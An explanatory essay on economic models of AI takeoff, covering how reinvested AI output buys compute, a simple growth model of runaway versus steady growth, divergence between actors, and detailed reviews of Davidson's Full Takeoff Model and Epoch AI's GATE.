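# Reinvesting AI output in compute: what economic takeoff models say about runaway and shared growth

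## How AI output pays for compute, and when such a loop runs away

Economic models of AI takeoff calculate how quickly AI and the economy would grow once AI systems can do much of the work that people do now. Many contain the same loop. AI systems perform tasks that people will pay for, which raises output or revenue. Part of the money buys more compute (computing hardware or the amount of calculation it performs). The new compute runs more copies of the existing AI systems or trains better ones, and these perform more tasks. Two well-known examples are Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model (2023), which follows a growing world economy, and GATE (2025), in which the research institute Epoch AI models how much of world output is worth investing in AI.

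Reinvestment loops are much older than AI. A farmer who sows part of the harvest runs one, and so does any economy that uses machines to build more machines. Such loops do not ordinarily run away, and growth theory has a fairly good explanation. Money can buy more machines, but not more people to work them. AI matters to the theory because it might let money buy more labour too.

Economists call the loop an economic feedback loop, since higher output pays for the capital or research that raises output again. In a technological feedback loop, better technology in one field speeds up research in that field or another without extra funding, as when AI systems help write better AI algorithms. Both loops increase what modellers call effective compute, which is compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that run on it.

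### A world economy and a single firm

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, draw the loop as a graph of arrows in which AI capabilities raise output, and output pays for the compute for training, experiments and running the models. In their model, "output" can stand for either GDP or the revenue of one AI firm.

In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, Sarah Friar (2026), OpenAI's chief financial officer, describes the company's business as a cycle in which revenue pays for the next round of compute. She reports that OpenAI had 0.2 gigawatts of compute in 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025, while annual recurring revenue rose from $2 billion to $6 billion to more than $20 billion. That is close to $10 billion of revenue per gigawatt in each of the three years. Three data points from a company with a stake in the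 conclusion are not enough to show that doubling compute doubles revenue. The models also got better over the period, and some of the improvement came from research rather than extra hardware.

The arithmetic that would keep such a cycle turning is simple enough. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* puts the cost of running an AI chip at about $2 an hour. If the chip could do the work of a human knowledge worker, it might earn $20 in that hour, or even $200, and anyone who owned one would want more. (The "if" is doing a lot here. 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, assumes the capable AI worker and asks what follows.)

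A firm can expand its compute more easily than the world economy can. It buys chips at a price that its own orders may hardly affect, and it can spend investors' money as well as its own revenue, so for some years its spending on compute may have little to do with what it earns. It can also grow by taking customers from a rival. The world economy can do none of this. It has to make every chip it adds and build the factories that make them, and building quickly costs more than building slowly (economists call the difference an adjustment cost). So a fast loop in one company's accounts is rather weak evidence about the loop in world GDP. Cunningham and colleagues think that firm-level loops could speed up AI capabilities without much effect on the wider economy.

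### The simplest model

Suppose that output depends on a single stock of capital, K, which one can picture as compute:

Y = aK^α

Here a is a productivity constant and α (alpha) is an elasticity, the percentage by which output rises when capital rises by 1 percent. Each year the owners reinvest a share s of output, and a fraction δ (delta) of the capital wears out or becomes obsolete:

dK/dt = sY − δK

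Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, gives this second line as the standard reinvestment equation of growth theory. Putting the first equation into the second and dividing by K yields the growth rate of capital:

growth rate = saK^(α−1) − δ

Whether this rate falls, holds still or rises as K gets larger depends only on whether α is below, equal to or above 1.

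Let a = 0.5, δ = 0.2 and the starting capital stock be 1. Because 1 raised to any power is 1, capital initially grows at the same rate in all three cases for a given reinvestment share. The rate is 5 percent a year with a share of 50 percent and 20 percent a year with a share of 80 percent. An observer therefore couldn't tell the cases apart from the capital stock at the start. The table gives the capital stock at later dates, calculated from the equation.

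| α | Reinvestment share | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 15 years | In the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.4 | stops at 1.6 |
| 0.5 | 80% | 1.9 | 2.7 | 3.2 | stops at 4 |
| 1 | 50% | 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.1 | 5% a year for ever |
| 1 | 80% | 2.7 | 7.4 | 20 | 20% a year for ever |
| 1.5 | 50% | 1.4 | 3.1 | 60 | infinite after 16 years |
| 1.5 | 80% | 8.1 | n/a | n/a | infinite after 7 years |

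When α is below 1, each new unit of capital adds less output than the one before. Davidson gives the example of a fixed number of workers who keep receiving machines. Eventually all the workers have their hands full, and another machine is nearly useless. Meanwhile, depreciation takes the same fraction of a growing capital stock, until all investment goes to replacing worn-out capital and growth stops. Reinvesting 80 percent of output instead of 50 percent makes the final level of output 60 percent higher but doesn't keep growth going.

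When α equals 1, K drops out of the growth rate, which becomes sa − δ. Reinvesting half of output gives 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.2, or 5 percent growth a year, and reinvesting 80 percent gives 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2, or 20 percent. The stock shrinks if the share is below 40 percent. This is the only case in which the reinvestment share permanently affects a steady growth rate, and it is probably the one people have in mind when they assume that investing more must permanently raise growth.

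With α above 1, the growth rate rises with the stock. At a share of 50 percent, the first quadrupling of capital takes eleven years, the next just under three, and the one after that about fourteen months. This is runaway growth, meaning that the growth rate keeps rising because of what the loop itself produces. Mathematicians call growth hyperbolic when the equations reach infinity at a finite date, as they do here. If the stock starts below a threshold, however, depreciation outruns investment and everything decays to nothing. For α = 1.5, the threshold is 0.64 at a share of 50 percent and 0.25 at a share of 80 percent, so an economy with a stock of 0.5 would shrink at the lower share and run away at the higher one.

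Depreciation cannot stop runaway growth once the system is past that point. *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth* (Jones, 2026) explains why for a richer model with both capital and ideas. Depreciation grows only in proportion to the stock, while the feedback grows more than proportionally, so the feedback exceeds depreciation once the stocks are large enough. Chad Jones obtained the proof from ChatGPT 5.2 Pro.

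In this model, the returns to capital determine whether growth can run away. The reinvestment share determines how fast the economy grows and how large a capital stock it needs before runaway growth can start. A society that invests too little could stay below that threshold indefinitely, even if its technology could support runaway growth. If α is 0.5, however, even a reinvestment share of 100 percent doesn't produce runaway growth.

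The model is best read as describing growth before α falls, which would happen at some point as energy, raw materials or something else ran short. Its infinities should not be read as forecasts, and Davidson himself lists "output going to infinity in finite time" among the objections to models of this kind. Cunningham and colleagues also allow for "growth spurts", in which a loop accelerates for a while and then weakens.

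### Why buyable labour changes the returns

In today's economy, α for ordinary capital is well below 1. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023), a review of the theoretical literature, uses a figure of 33 percent for capital's share of income, which in a competitive economy equals the elasticity α. The rest goes mostly to labour, and the supply of labour does not grow when output rises.

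In the theory Davidson sets out, for most of history more ideas led to more output, more output fed more people, and more people had more ideas. Growth sped up over thousands of years, as the theory predicts. Then, around 1880, people in the richest countries began to have fewer children as they grew richer, so more output no longer led to more people. Since about 1900, output per person in the leading economies has grown at a steady 2 percent or so a year. Davidson argues that AI systems able to replace human workers would restore the loop, with more output paying for more AI systems instead of feeding more people. Poor data for the distant past weaken this history, but the argument about AI does not depend entirely on it.

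The first step of that argument doesn't depend on new ideas. An economy with twice the workers and twice the factories should produce about twice as much, which economists call constant returns to scale. Nobody can double the workers today, but if "workers" include AI systems that run on purchased hardware, then reinvested output can double everything at once, and α moves from about a third to about 1. Trammell and Korinek show the extreme version, in which machines replace people perfectly and output is AK + BL, where L is a fixed number of people and A can be read as the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. With A held constant, the economy grows exponentially through accumulation alone.

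In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) roughly estimated how fast such an economy could grow. They multiplied a common estimate of the computation a human brain performs by the price of hardware, and got about $15,000 for a machine that does the work of one person. At that price, and with no further technological progress, their model economy grows by more than 30 percent a year if it saves at least 20 percent of its output, an ordinary saving rate in Western history. The weak point is the $15,000 figure, which assumes that AI software is as efficient as the brain and can do the average worker's job. If the AI worker costs ten times as much, the economy has to save 100 percent of its output to grow that fast.

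This is still the middle case of the simple model, in which growth is fast but steady. The step above 1 comes from research. A new design or algorithm, unlike a machine, can serve the whole economy at once, so output that pays for research raises the productivity of all existing capital. But research has diminishing returns, meaning that each improvement takes more effort than the last. The number of researchers has grown exponentially over the past 80 years, while output per person has kept growing at a constant rate. Growth models in which technology comes from research and new ideas get harder to find in this way are called semi-endogenous. Cunningham and colleagues write the strength of this effect as β (beta), which is larger when ideas get harder to find more quickly.

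Erdil and Besiroglu show that diminishing returns to research need not stop the loop. Drawing on work by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues on the United States, they estimate that 1 percent growth in research effort supports about 0.32 percent growth in technology. If output could buy only ideas, the process would fade. But output also buys capital, including AI labour, and in their model the exponent on capital, α, adds to the 0.32 from research. Growth is hyperbolic if the sum is greater than 1, which means α must be above 0.68. If an economy already has constant returns because it can buy its workers, any positive return to research makes its growth hyperbolic.

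One strength of the argument is that it follows from models economists built to explain ordinary growth, before AI was in question. But it also relies on a figure of 0.32 from a world of human researchers, and it assumes AI that can replace people across the economy. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate about even odds of widespread automation, and the growth that would follow, by the end of this century. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) derive a general form of the condition, that growth runs away if the technological and economic loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. This can happen even if automation is incomplete. In Jones's example, half the tasks are automated in both goods production and research. Growth from capital alone or ideas alone would fade, but the two together produce runaway growth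 if a 1 percent improvement in technology raises output by more than half a percent.

### When one input holds back the rest

That result depends heavily on how easily the automated tasks can make up for the others. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input or task can replace another. When it is well below 1, the scarce input limits total output. For example, a laboratory with a million AI researchers and no spare chips to run experiments on would gain little from another million researchers. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) applies the measure to research compute and cognitive labour, calling them substitutes when the elasticity is above 1 and complements when it is below 1. Jones's example uses an elasticity of 1, the Cobb-Douglas case, in which more of one input can always compensate for less of another, though at a worsening rate.

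Trammell and Korinek report that the elasticity of substitution between capital and human labour is no higher than 1 today. Their "transformative AI" is, in effect, AI that raises this elasticity far enough above 1 for capital to drive growth without more people. If some human task stays essential and hard to replace, α falls back below 1 however much compute the economy buys.

Even with full automation, reinvestment could not increase a few inputs, such as land. Trammell and Korinek work through a case in which land and other natural resources take 5 percent of income and the other 95 percent goes to inputs that investment can increase. Growth then settles at 1/(1 − 0.95), or 20 times, the rate of technological progress, compared with about 1.5 times in an economy with today's capital share of 33 percent. If technology improved by 1 percent a year, the economy would grow by 20 percent a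 year. Mathematically this is steady growth rather than runaway growth, though the difference would probably matter little to people living through it.

*Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* from Forethought, a research institute in Oxford, puts the chance that chip production alone could sustain accelerating progress at about 80 percent. This figure is a subjective estimate rather than the output of a fitted model.

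### What "explosive" means, and whose growth it is

The land example shows why it matters that papers define "explosive growth" differently. Davidson (2021) defines it as growth in world output of more than 30 percent a year, roughly ten times the present rate. Erdil and Besiroglu use nearly the same threshold, but require output to exceed 130 percent of its previous peak, so that a rebound after a disaster does not count. In the 2026 paper, Davidson and colleagues instead use the term for growth whose rate keeps rising, however high or low that rate is.

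Growth can meet either definition of "explosive" without meeting the other. In the simple model with α = 1, a = 1 and a reinvestment share of 60 percent, growth stays at 40 percent a year forever, which is explosive only by the first definition. With α = 1.5, output grows one and a half times as fast as capital, so in the row of the table with a share of 50 percent, output growth starts at 7.5 percent a year. That path is explosive by the second definition from the start, but output growth passes 30 percent only after about nine years. "Runaway growth" is the less ambiguous name for the second idea. Cunningham and colleagues call something close to it "self-sustaining acceleration" and keep "intelligence explosion" for AI capabilities that reach infinity in finite time.

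Divergence means that one actor's share of total output or compute keeps rising towards 100 percent. It is separate from runaway growth. One country or firm might end up with nearly everything while the total grows at a steady rate, and total output might run away while every country keeps its share.

In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), whether a larger economy extends its lead depends on the growth regime. If the American economy is eight times the size of the British one and both grow at the same exponential rate, it will still be eight times the size in a century. If both follow the same runaway path, the larger economy is further along it and grows faster, so its lead widens even if policy and talent are the same. In the simple model, with α = 1.5 and a reinvestment share of 50 percent, one country's capital stock of 4 grows at 30 percent a year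 while another's stock of 1 grows at 5 percent. With α = 0.5, the same two countries would end up with equal stocks.

But runaway growth is neither necessary nor sufficient for divergence. Suppose two actors start at equal size in the steady case, and one reinvests 50 percent while the other reinvests 80 percent. They grow at 5 and 20 percent a year, and after twenty years the second holds more than 90 percent of the capital, even though neither growth rate has changed. Countries on a runaway path, meanwhile, accelerate more or less together if they trade with each other or copy each other's inventions (economists call the part of one actor's progress that others can use a spillover). Firms also face prices and rivals, so models of competing AI companies have to include both, which the one-equation model does not.

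The reinvestment share therefore mostly affects how fast the total grows. But if two actors reinvest at different rates, that difference can determine how the total is divided between them, even when growth does not run away. The Full Takeoff Model and GATE describe a whole economy without competing firms, so a runaway path in either model does not show who would own the compute at the end.

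## Davidson's Full Takeoff Model: a growing world economy pays for compute

The one-equation model treats all capital alike and does not represent what AI can do. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) addresses both gaps with the Full Takeoff Model, a simulation of the world economy. The model tracks chips, algorithms, research and world output separately, and spending on compute rises as the world gets richer. Davidson built it at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, and Epoch AI wrote the code and ran the simulations. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* introduces the website where anyone can change the inputs.

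The main output of Davidson's model is the number of years between AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate all of them, with each task weighted by what people earned from it in 2020. "Readily" means that adopting the AI would be profitable and would take less than a year of adjustment. "Automate" means that there is also enough compute to run a copy for every worker replaced. A three-year takeoff is therefore a claim about what AI could do, and businesses might take much longer to adopt it.

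### One time step

Davidson measures an AI system's ability by the effective compute that went into training it, and he follows only the largest training run in the world:

effective compute = software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent on the run

A FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. "Software" is the efficiency of current algorithms relative to those of 2020, so if today's algorithms need half as many operations for the same result, software equals 2. Because the three terms multiply, their growth rates add. (These are continuously compounded rates, as are the others in this model. A rate of 22 percent means doubling about every three years.)

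Each time step starts with this product, which determines how many tasks AI can do. With Davidson's best-guess inputs, a training run of 10^32 FLOP using 2020 algorithms yields AI that can perform 20 percent of cognitive tasks, and a run of 10^36 FLOP yields AI that can perform all of them. Better algorithms reach the same levels with fewer physical operations.

The next part of the step is production. According to the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, there are three production functions: one for goods and services, one for hardware research and one for software research. Each combines capital, labour, effective compute, the level of automation and total factor productivity (the general efficiency with which an economy uses its inputs). All three have the CES form, which stands for constant elasticity of substitution. A stripped-down version with no capital is enough to reproduce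 Davidson's published figures for the effect of automation:

Y = [x·a^ρ + (1 − x)·h^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here x is the share of tasks that AI performs, a is AI's output on each of those tasks, and h is human output on each remaining task. The parameter ρ (rho) sets how much the tasks still done by humans limit total output. Davidson's best guess for ρ is −0.5, which corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of two-thirds.

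Suppose AI takes over half the tasks. People move to the other half, so human output per remaining task doubles. If AI matches this new human level on its tasks, total output also doubles. If AI output per task is ten times the new human level, total output is about 4.6 times its starting level, and at a hundred times it is about 6.6. Even with unlimited AI, total output can't exceed 8 times its starting level. In general, automating a share x of tasks multiplies output by at least 1/(1 − x) and, with ρ at −0.5, by at most 1/(1 − x)^3. For 20 percent of tasks, that is between 1.25 and about 2, and for 75 percent, between 4 and 64.

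The full model adds tasks that only machines and equipment can do, and these limit output even when AI does all the cognitive work. Davidson's "wild guess" is that unlimited AI workers with no additional physical capital would raise world output about sixfold and the pace of hardware research about a hundredfold. In software research, compute for experiments plays the role of physical capital.

Research then improves chips and algorithms by this rule:

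growth in technology = r × growth in cumulative research input

Davidson estimates r from historical data. For graphics processors between 2006 and 2022, cumulative research spending grew at 5.4 percent a year and FLOP per dollar at 28 percent, which gives an r of 5.2. For software he uses 1.25, based on much poorer data. On the usual definition, r is 1 divided by β, so β is about 0.2 for hardware and 0.8 for software. He also lets r for hardware fall towards zero as chips approach physical limits, and he penalizes research done in parallel, because doubling the number of researchers in one year less than doubles that year's progress.

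In this rule, the effects of AI labour and human spending multiply. If people double what they put into hardware research while automation doubles the value of each unit, total research input rises fourfold. Each step ends with better chips, better algorithms and more output. A share of that output buys compute for a larger training run, and the calculation starts again.

The number of workers and total factor productivity stay outside the loop. They grow at fixed rates, which without AI would make the world economy grow at about 3 percent a year. In Davidson's model, AI speeds up research on chips and AI algorithms but not research in general. This leaves out the step that produced hyperbolic growth in Erdil and Besiroglu's model, where research raised the productivity of the whole economy.

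### Investment follows a rule

Investment in the model grows at preset rates, without anyone comparing the return on a new chip factory with other uses of the money. The rates jump once, when the world "wakes up" to what AI is worth. By default, this happens when AI could readily automate 6 percent of cognitive tasks. Workers earn roughly half of the world's output of about $100 trillion, so 6 percent of their work is worth about $3 trillion a year.

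Before wake-up, the labour and capital in hardware research grow at about 4 percent a year, and the labour in software research grows at about 20 percent. The full *Takeoff speeds report* explains where the rates after wake-up come from.

| What grows | Rate after wake-up | Main comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| World spending on compute | 22% a year, plausibly 10% to 40% | Revenue of the chip maker TSMC (14% to 29%), wartime munitions output (20% to 45%), time to build a chip factory |
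| Share of the world's compute in the largest training run | about 75% a year | Growth of about 150% a year from 2012 to 2018, reduced for engineering difficulties |
| Hardware research | 17% a year, plausibly 8% to 35% | American defence and civilian research after 1950 (15% to 17%), research at Nvidia and ASML |
| Software research | 25% a year | Its recent growth of about 20% |

Davidson calls these numbers "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data", and they are not entirely consistent. At a rate of 75 percent, the share of compute in the largest run roughly doubles each year, but the summary describes it as tripling. Another passage of the full report gives a rate of 110 percent, which does correspond to tripling.

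The model caps spending as a share of world output. Annual spending on compute can grow faster than the economy only until it reaches 10 percent of output. The largest training run can use at most about 10 percent of the world's compute, so spending on a single run is capped at about 1 percent of output. The cap on hardware research spending is 3 percent in the full report and 1 percent in the summary. In most simulations, full automation arrives before compute spending reaches its cap.

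In the terms of the simple model, the reinvestment share s rises on a timetable until it hits a cap. Output affects investment mainly through its growth rate. If AI raises the growth of world output from 3 to 7 percent a year, spending on the largest run grows 4 percentage points faster than it would under the timetable alone. Faster growth also brings more physical capital into hardware research. But investors do not change the share they invest in response to the return on AI.

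Davidson notes that the money for the surge after wake-up could come from AI companies reinvesting their revenue or from outside investors impressed by demonstrations. The timetable has to cover both sources, and he models neither in detail. The model therefore doesn't show whether AI companies could pay for their own expansion, although it does contain a loop from world output to compute.

The rates are also meant to describe how fast factories can make chips, because Davidson expects production, rather than buyers' willingness to pay, to be the limit after wake-up. He ignores the rise in chip prices that such demand would cause. *GATE* (2025) handles the same difficulty with explicit adjustment costs and lets a planner choose how much to invest.

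### The gap between 20 percent and all tasks

How long takeoff lasts depends heavily on how much more effective compute it takes to train AI that can do every cognitive task than AI that can do a fifth of them. Davidson calls this difference the effective FLOP gap. His best guess is 10,000 times as much compute (4 orders of magnitude), but he finds anything from 1 to 8 orders of magnitude plausible.

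The evidence for it is indirect. GPT-3 took a few hundred times as much training as GPT-2, and Davidson guesses that two more improvements of that size would close the gap, which suggests it is about 5 orders of magnitude. Extrapolations of language-model benchmarks suggest a similar gap, with the hardest tests requiring 4 or 5 orders of magnitude more training than the easiest. Paid work is more varied than a set of language tests, so the true gap could be larger.

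Evidence from human brains suggests a smaller gap. Studies of brain volume and IQ imply that a 10 percent larger brain adds about 4.5 points. Extrapolated very far, this makes a tenfold larger brain worth about 110 points, roughly the difference between someone who can do little paid work and someone who can do almost any. A tenfold larger AI model needs about a hundred times as much training compute, so the gap would be 2 orders of magnitude. The weakness of this argument is that AI abilities do not advance together along a single scale of intelligence. For example, a pocket calculator can multiply seven-digit numbers, which a person with an IQ of 45 cannot do.

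Practical obstacles also narrow the gap. If part of a job is hard to hand over without reorganising the rest, AI may automate very little until it can almost do the whole job, and then automate a great deal at once.

If the difficulty of full automation is held fixed, a wider gap makes takeoff slower but brings full automation sooner, because useful AI arrives earlier and has more time to speed up research.

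### About three years, with a wide range

Davidson first estimated takeoff in a world where AI is demonstrated but never put to work. Devoting a larger share of the world's chips to the largest training run covers about one of the four orders of magnitude. Growth in spending, chips and algorithms covers the other three at about 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, so takeoff lasts about eight years. The full model, which includes delays and bottlenecks, gives twelve years without automation and five when AI does some of the work.

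The headline figure comes from 10,000 simulations with randomly drawn inputs. The gap in these simulations is narrower on average (3.3 orders of magnitude), which shortens takeoff to about four years. In many of them, AI research is also easier to automate than other work, which shortens takeoff further, to about three years. The median takeoff is 2.9 years, with a tenth of the simulations below 0.8 years and a tenth above 12.5. These figures exclude simulations in which full automation comes after 2100. The median date for full automation is 2043. Epoch AI's description of the model gives slightly different medians: 2045 for full automation and 3.6 years for takeoff.

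Cutting the median training requirement from about 10^36 to about 10^31 FLOP shortens the median takeoff to 1.7 years and brings full automation forward to 2033. After adjusting for what the model leaves out, Davidson keeps the median at three years but widens the range, with a 10% chance that takeoff lasts less than 0.3 years and a 10% chance that it lasts more than 20.

Davidson varied each input from its cautious to its aggressive value while holding the others fixed, and found that the growth rates of investment were not among the seven inputs with the largest effect on takeoff. The training requirement had the largest effect, followed by the effective FLOP gap. The other five were the penalty for parallel research, the returns to software research, the relative ease of automating AI research, the strength of bottlenecks in research, and how far extra thinking time can replace training.

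In the first stage of the estimate, closing a gap of three orders of magnitude at 0.4 a year takes seven and a half years. If world spending on compute grows at 10 percent a year instead of 22, this becomes about eight and a half years, and at 40 percent it becomes a little over six. Spending growth therefore matters, but uncertainty about the size of the gap matters more, because the gap might be 1 order of magnitude or 8.

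Very short takeoffs are the exception. In most simulations where takeoff lasts under a year, the gap is small and many existing chips can be moved into one enormous training run. Spending can then close most of the gap before research has had much time to contribute.

### How much comes from reinvested output

Davidson's slides, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, divide the growth of effective compute into three parts, each measured in orders of magnitude per year.

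| Source of growth | Decade before 2023 | During takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Larger budgets for training runs | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Falling price of compute | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Improved algorithms | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| All three together | 1.0 | 1.3 |

Half of the growth in the decade before 2023 came from spending more on training runs. During takeoff that share falls to less than a quarter, mainly because AI speeds up work on algorithms. At these rates, crossing a gap of 3.5 orders of magnitude takes 2.7 years. Algorithms account for about 2.2 of the 3.5, spending for 0.8, and cheaper compute for 0.5.

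Even the 0.3 for spending comes mostly from the timetable rather than from higher output. We can estimate the contribution of higher output from Davidson's median doubling times for world output, which are 21 years at ten years before full automation, 8.4 years at five, 2.4 years at two and 0.7 years at one. Subtracting the 3 percent growth expected without AI leaves the extra spending growth from the loop. The next table converts everything to orders of magnitude a year.

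| Years before full automation | Better algorithms | Cheaper compute | Extra spending from faster output growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| 5 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.42 |

So the loop from world output to compute hardly matters until the last two years, and even then it is the smallest of the three contributions. The numbers are rough, since each median comes from a different simulation. They probably also overstate the loop. Davidson thinks output grows too fast in the model because it assumes no delay in adopting AI.

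Research spending also drives part of the progress in chips and algorithms, but it affects chips slowly. The research rule depends on cumulative spending, and new spending adds little to the large existing total. If annual spending on hardware research suddenly starts growing at 17 percent instead of 5, the cumulative total takes about eight years to reach even 10 percent growth. Davidson worries that he made this too slow by leaving out the possibility that spending doubles overnight.

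Output growth in these simulations passes 30 percent a year and keeps accelerating, so it is explosive in both senses of the word. But the model does not include a formula for when growth runs away, such as the one Davidson and colleagues derived in 2026. It also includes constraints that would eventually slow growth, such as the ceilings on spending, the physical limits of chips and the tasks that need machinery. Davidson built the model to study the approach to full automation and puts much less weight on its results after that point.

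### A largest training run with no owner

In the model, the largest training run belongs to no particular company or country, and the resulting AI is used across the whole world economy. The model also has only one level of software, which implies complete spillover, since an improvement made anywhere is immediately available everywhere.

The cap on the largest training run is the closest the model comes to representing a leading developer. Using ten percent of the world's compute for a year could mean using 30 percent of all chips for four months. Davidson considered this a realistic maximum for technical and economic reasons. The cap is not an estimate of one firm's market share, and the simulation does not raise it when the owner of the last run earns more than its rivals.

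Davidson describes how a short takeoff might happen if one large actor bought most of a year's output from TSMC or Nvidia and trained a model a hundred times larger than any before it. If the gap is 2 orders of magnitude or less, that purchase alone might be enough to cross it. He points out that developers could rule this out by scaling up early, which would leave no room for a sudden jump, though this might also bring advanced AI forward by years.

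Davidson also argues that a faster takeoff leaves less time for AI to spread, so fewer actors would matter and one of them would be more likely to gain a decisive advantage. This is a reasonable argument about the model's result, but the simulation cannot test it. A model would need at least a second buyer, a price for chips and some limit on copying to test whether the buyer of the chips would stay ahead. Davidson considered the case of a single country in an essay two years later.

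### Objections

Davidson calls his treatment of investment "hacky" and lists the missing incentives among the model's limitations. This is the most important objection for reinvestment. If AI companies capture little of the value they create, the money for larger runs may never appear, but the model's timetable would still include it. The timetable could also be too late, because investors who foresee full automation might spend long before AI can do 6 percent of tasks.

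In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, an outside reviewer raises several technical problems, including weak evidence for the gap between the easiest and the hardest paid tasks. The reviewer argues that the amount of training it takes to go from a weak to a strong Go player shows little about this gap, since AI has already passed people at some tasks and barely started on others. At best such comparisons set a minimum, and averaging several minimums produces an estimate that is too low. The published report uses the picture the reviewer recommended, of a landscape of tasks that a rising tide gradually covers, and gives comparisons between different kinds of task more weight than comparisons within one kind, but it still averages them. If the reviewer is right, takeoff would be slower than Davidson estimates.

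The same reviewer doubts that hardware and software simply multiply. In one comparison, transformers (the design behind current language models) improved faster with extra compute than LSTMs, an older design, so their advantage grew with the size of the training run. If that trend continued from 10^24 to 10^36 FLOP, this single change of design would be worth about 150 times more than the model allows. Several such changes would make takeoff much faster. Because this evidence is extrapolated from one pair of designs over 12 orders of magnitude, it is more useful for showing that the assumption is fragile than for replacing it.

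Delays in adopting AI are a third problem. Growth cannot keep accelerating without limit if every new system takes some minimum time to put to use. Davidson's definition of "readily" allows for up to a year of adjustment, but the simulation includes no delay. He replies that delays should be short in AI research and chip production, where there are fewer regulations and no wary customers, and he adds about 30 percent to his estimate of takeoff length for delays and other difficulties. But he also raises the probability of a takeoff shorter than a year by about 10 percentage points, mostly to allow for a sudden jump in AI abilities.

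The reviewer also wanted the model to include a tradeoff between training and thinking time, because a smaller AI system that thinks for longer can match a larger one. Davidson's published version includes this tradeoff, which makes full automation arrive about five years earlier in his best-guess case.

The reviewer also suggested two tests that go further than the published summary. One was to start the model in 2012 and see how well it predicted the following decade. The other was to test each input across many values of the others, since an investment rate might matter a lot when the gap is small and hardly at all when the gap is at its default value. The ranking of the seven inputs doesn't show whether this is the case. The reviewer compared the whole project to forecasting the industrial revolution in 1750 without knowing about electricity, but also called it close to the best that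 this kind of analysis can do.

### Which inputs have dated

The dollar figures describe the world of about 2022. Davidson put the market for AI chips at about $20 billion a year and semiconductor research at $70 to $80 billion. He believed that AI could readily automate less than 1 percent of cognitive tasks. The largest known training run, Google's PaLM, used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP and cost an estimated $10 million. He expected the largest run of 2030 to cost about $4 billion.

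Several of these starting points are now far too low. Developers have trained much larger models than PaLM. By Friar's figures, OpenAI's annual recurring revenue in 2025 was about as large as the whole AI chip market in Davidson's inputs. The company's compute slightly more than tripled each year between 2023 and 2025. In Davidson's model, spending on the largest training run grows fastest just after wake-up, by a factor of about 2.6 a year.

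The growth in one company's power supply suggests that investment in compute can rise well before AI automates 6 percent of cognitive work, and that a single wake-up date was a poor description of how investors would behave, although one company's power supply doesn't measure world spending on compute. Users can easily update the starting values on the public website. The length of takeoff is more sensitive to the gap of 4 orders of magnitude, the value of ρ and the future returns to research, and higher spending is much weaker evidence about those.

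## GATE: choosing how much of world output to invest in AI

In Davidson's model, spending on compute follows a preset schedule regardless of what it earns. In Epoch AI's 2025 model, GATE (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous), an imagined social planner instead looks ahead over decades of automation and chooses how much of each year's world output to spend on AI. "Endogenous" means that the model calculates quantities such as investment instead of taking them as inputs.

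The loop in *GATE* has three modules. The first turns money into effective compute, the next turns effective compute into automated tasks, and the last turns automated tasks into output, which the planner divides between consumption and new investment. The default settings describe the world at the start of 2025, with annual output of $110 trillion and 3.6 billion workers.

### From money to effective compute

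The planner can buy hardware, pay for research into better hardware, or pay for research into better algorithms. Both kinds of research follow the same rule. For hardware it is:

growth rate of H = θ · H^(−φ) · I^λ · (log Hmax − log H) / (log Hmax − log H0)

H is the number of FLOP a year that a dollar's worth of chips can perform, and I is yearly spending on hardware research. The exponent λ (lambda) sets how much a bigger budget speeds up progress, and φ (phi) sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. The constant θ (theta) is chosen so that the equation matches the recent rate of progress. The fraction at the end equals 1 at the starting efficiency, H0, and shrinks to 0 as H approaches a physical ceiling, Hmax.

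| Default setting | Hardware | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Research spending at the start | $100 billion a year | $5 billion a year |
| Growth in efficiency at the start | 27.5% a year | 70% a year |
| Room for improvement below the ceiling | 100,000 times | 10,000 times |
| λ | 0.14 | 0.14 |

With λ at 0.14, a tenfold increase in the research budget speeds up progress by less than 40 percent. Epoch AI got this λ by taking a value of 0.4 from the history of the chess program Stockfish and multiplying it by 0.35, because part of any budget increase goes to higher prices rather than more research.

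When research spending grows steadily and the ceiling is far away, efficiency grows λ/φ times as fast as spending. Epoch AI's documentation for the model gives this ratio as 5.2 for hardware and 1.25 for software. The exponents in the paper imply only 1.8 and 0.44, because the factor of 0.35 reduces λ there without a matching change in φ. According to Epoch AI, a ratio that stays above 1 leads to hyperbolic growth, while a ratio below 1 means that progress slows despite rising investment. The discrepancy therefore matters most for software, where the ratio is above 1 in the documentation but below 1 in the paper.

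Unlike Davidson's model, GATE does not include AI workers in its research equations. AI speeds up research only by increasing the output that the planner can spend on it. The model therefore almost completely isolates the economic feedback loop.

The stock of effective compute, C, changes according to:

dC/dt = C · (growth rate of S) − 0.3C + (new hardware in dollars) · H · S

S is software efficiency. A better algorithm immediately improves every chip in use, whereas a better chip design helps only once somebody has built the chips. The 30 percent annual loss is based on failure rates among the 18,688 graphics processors in the Titan supercomputer. Heat also sets a limit of about 2 × 10^38 FLOP a year, but that is 20 billion times the compute available for running AI at the start.

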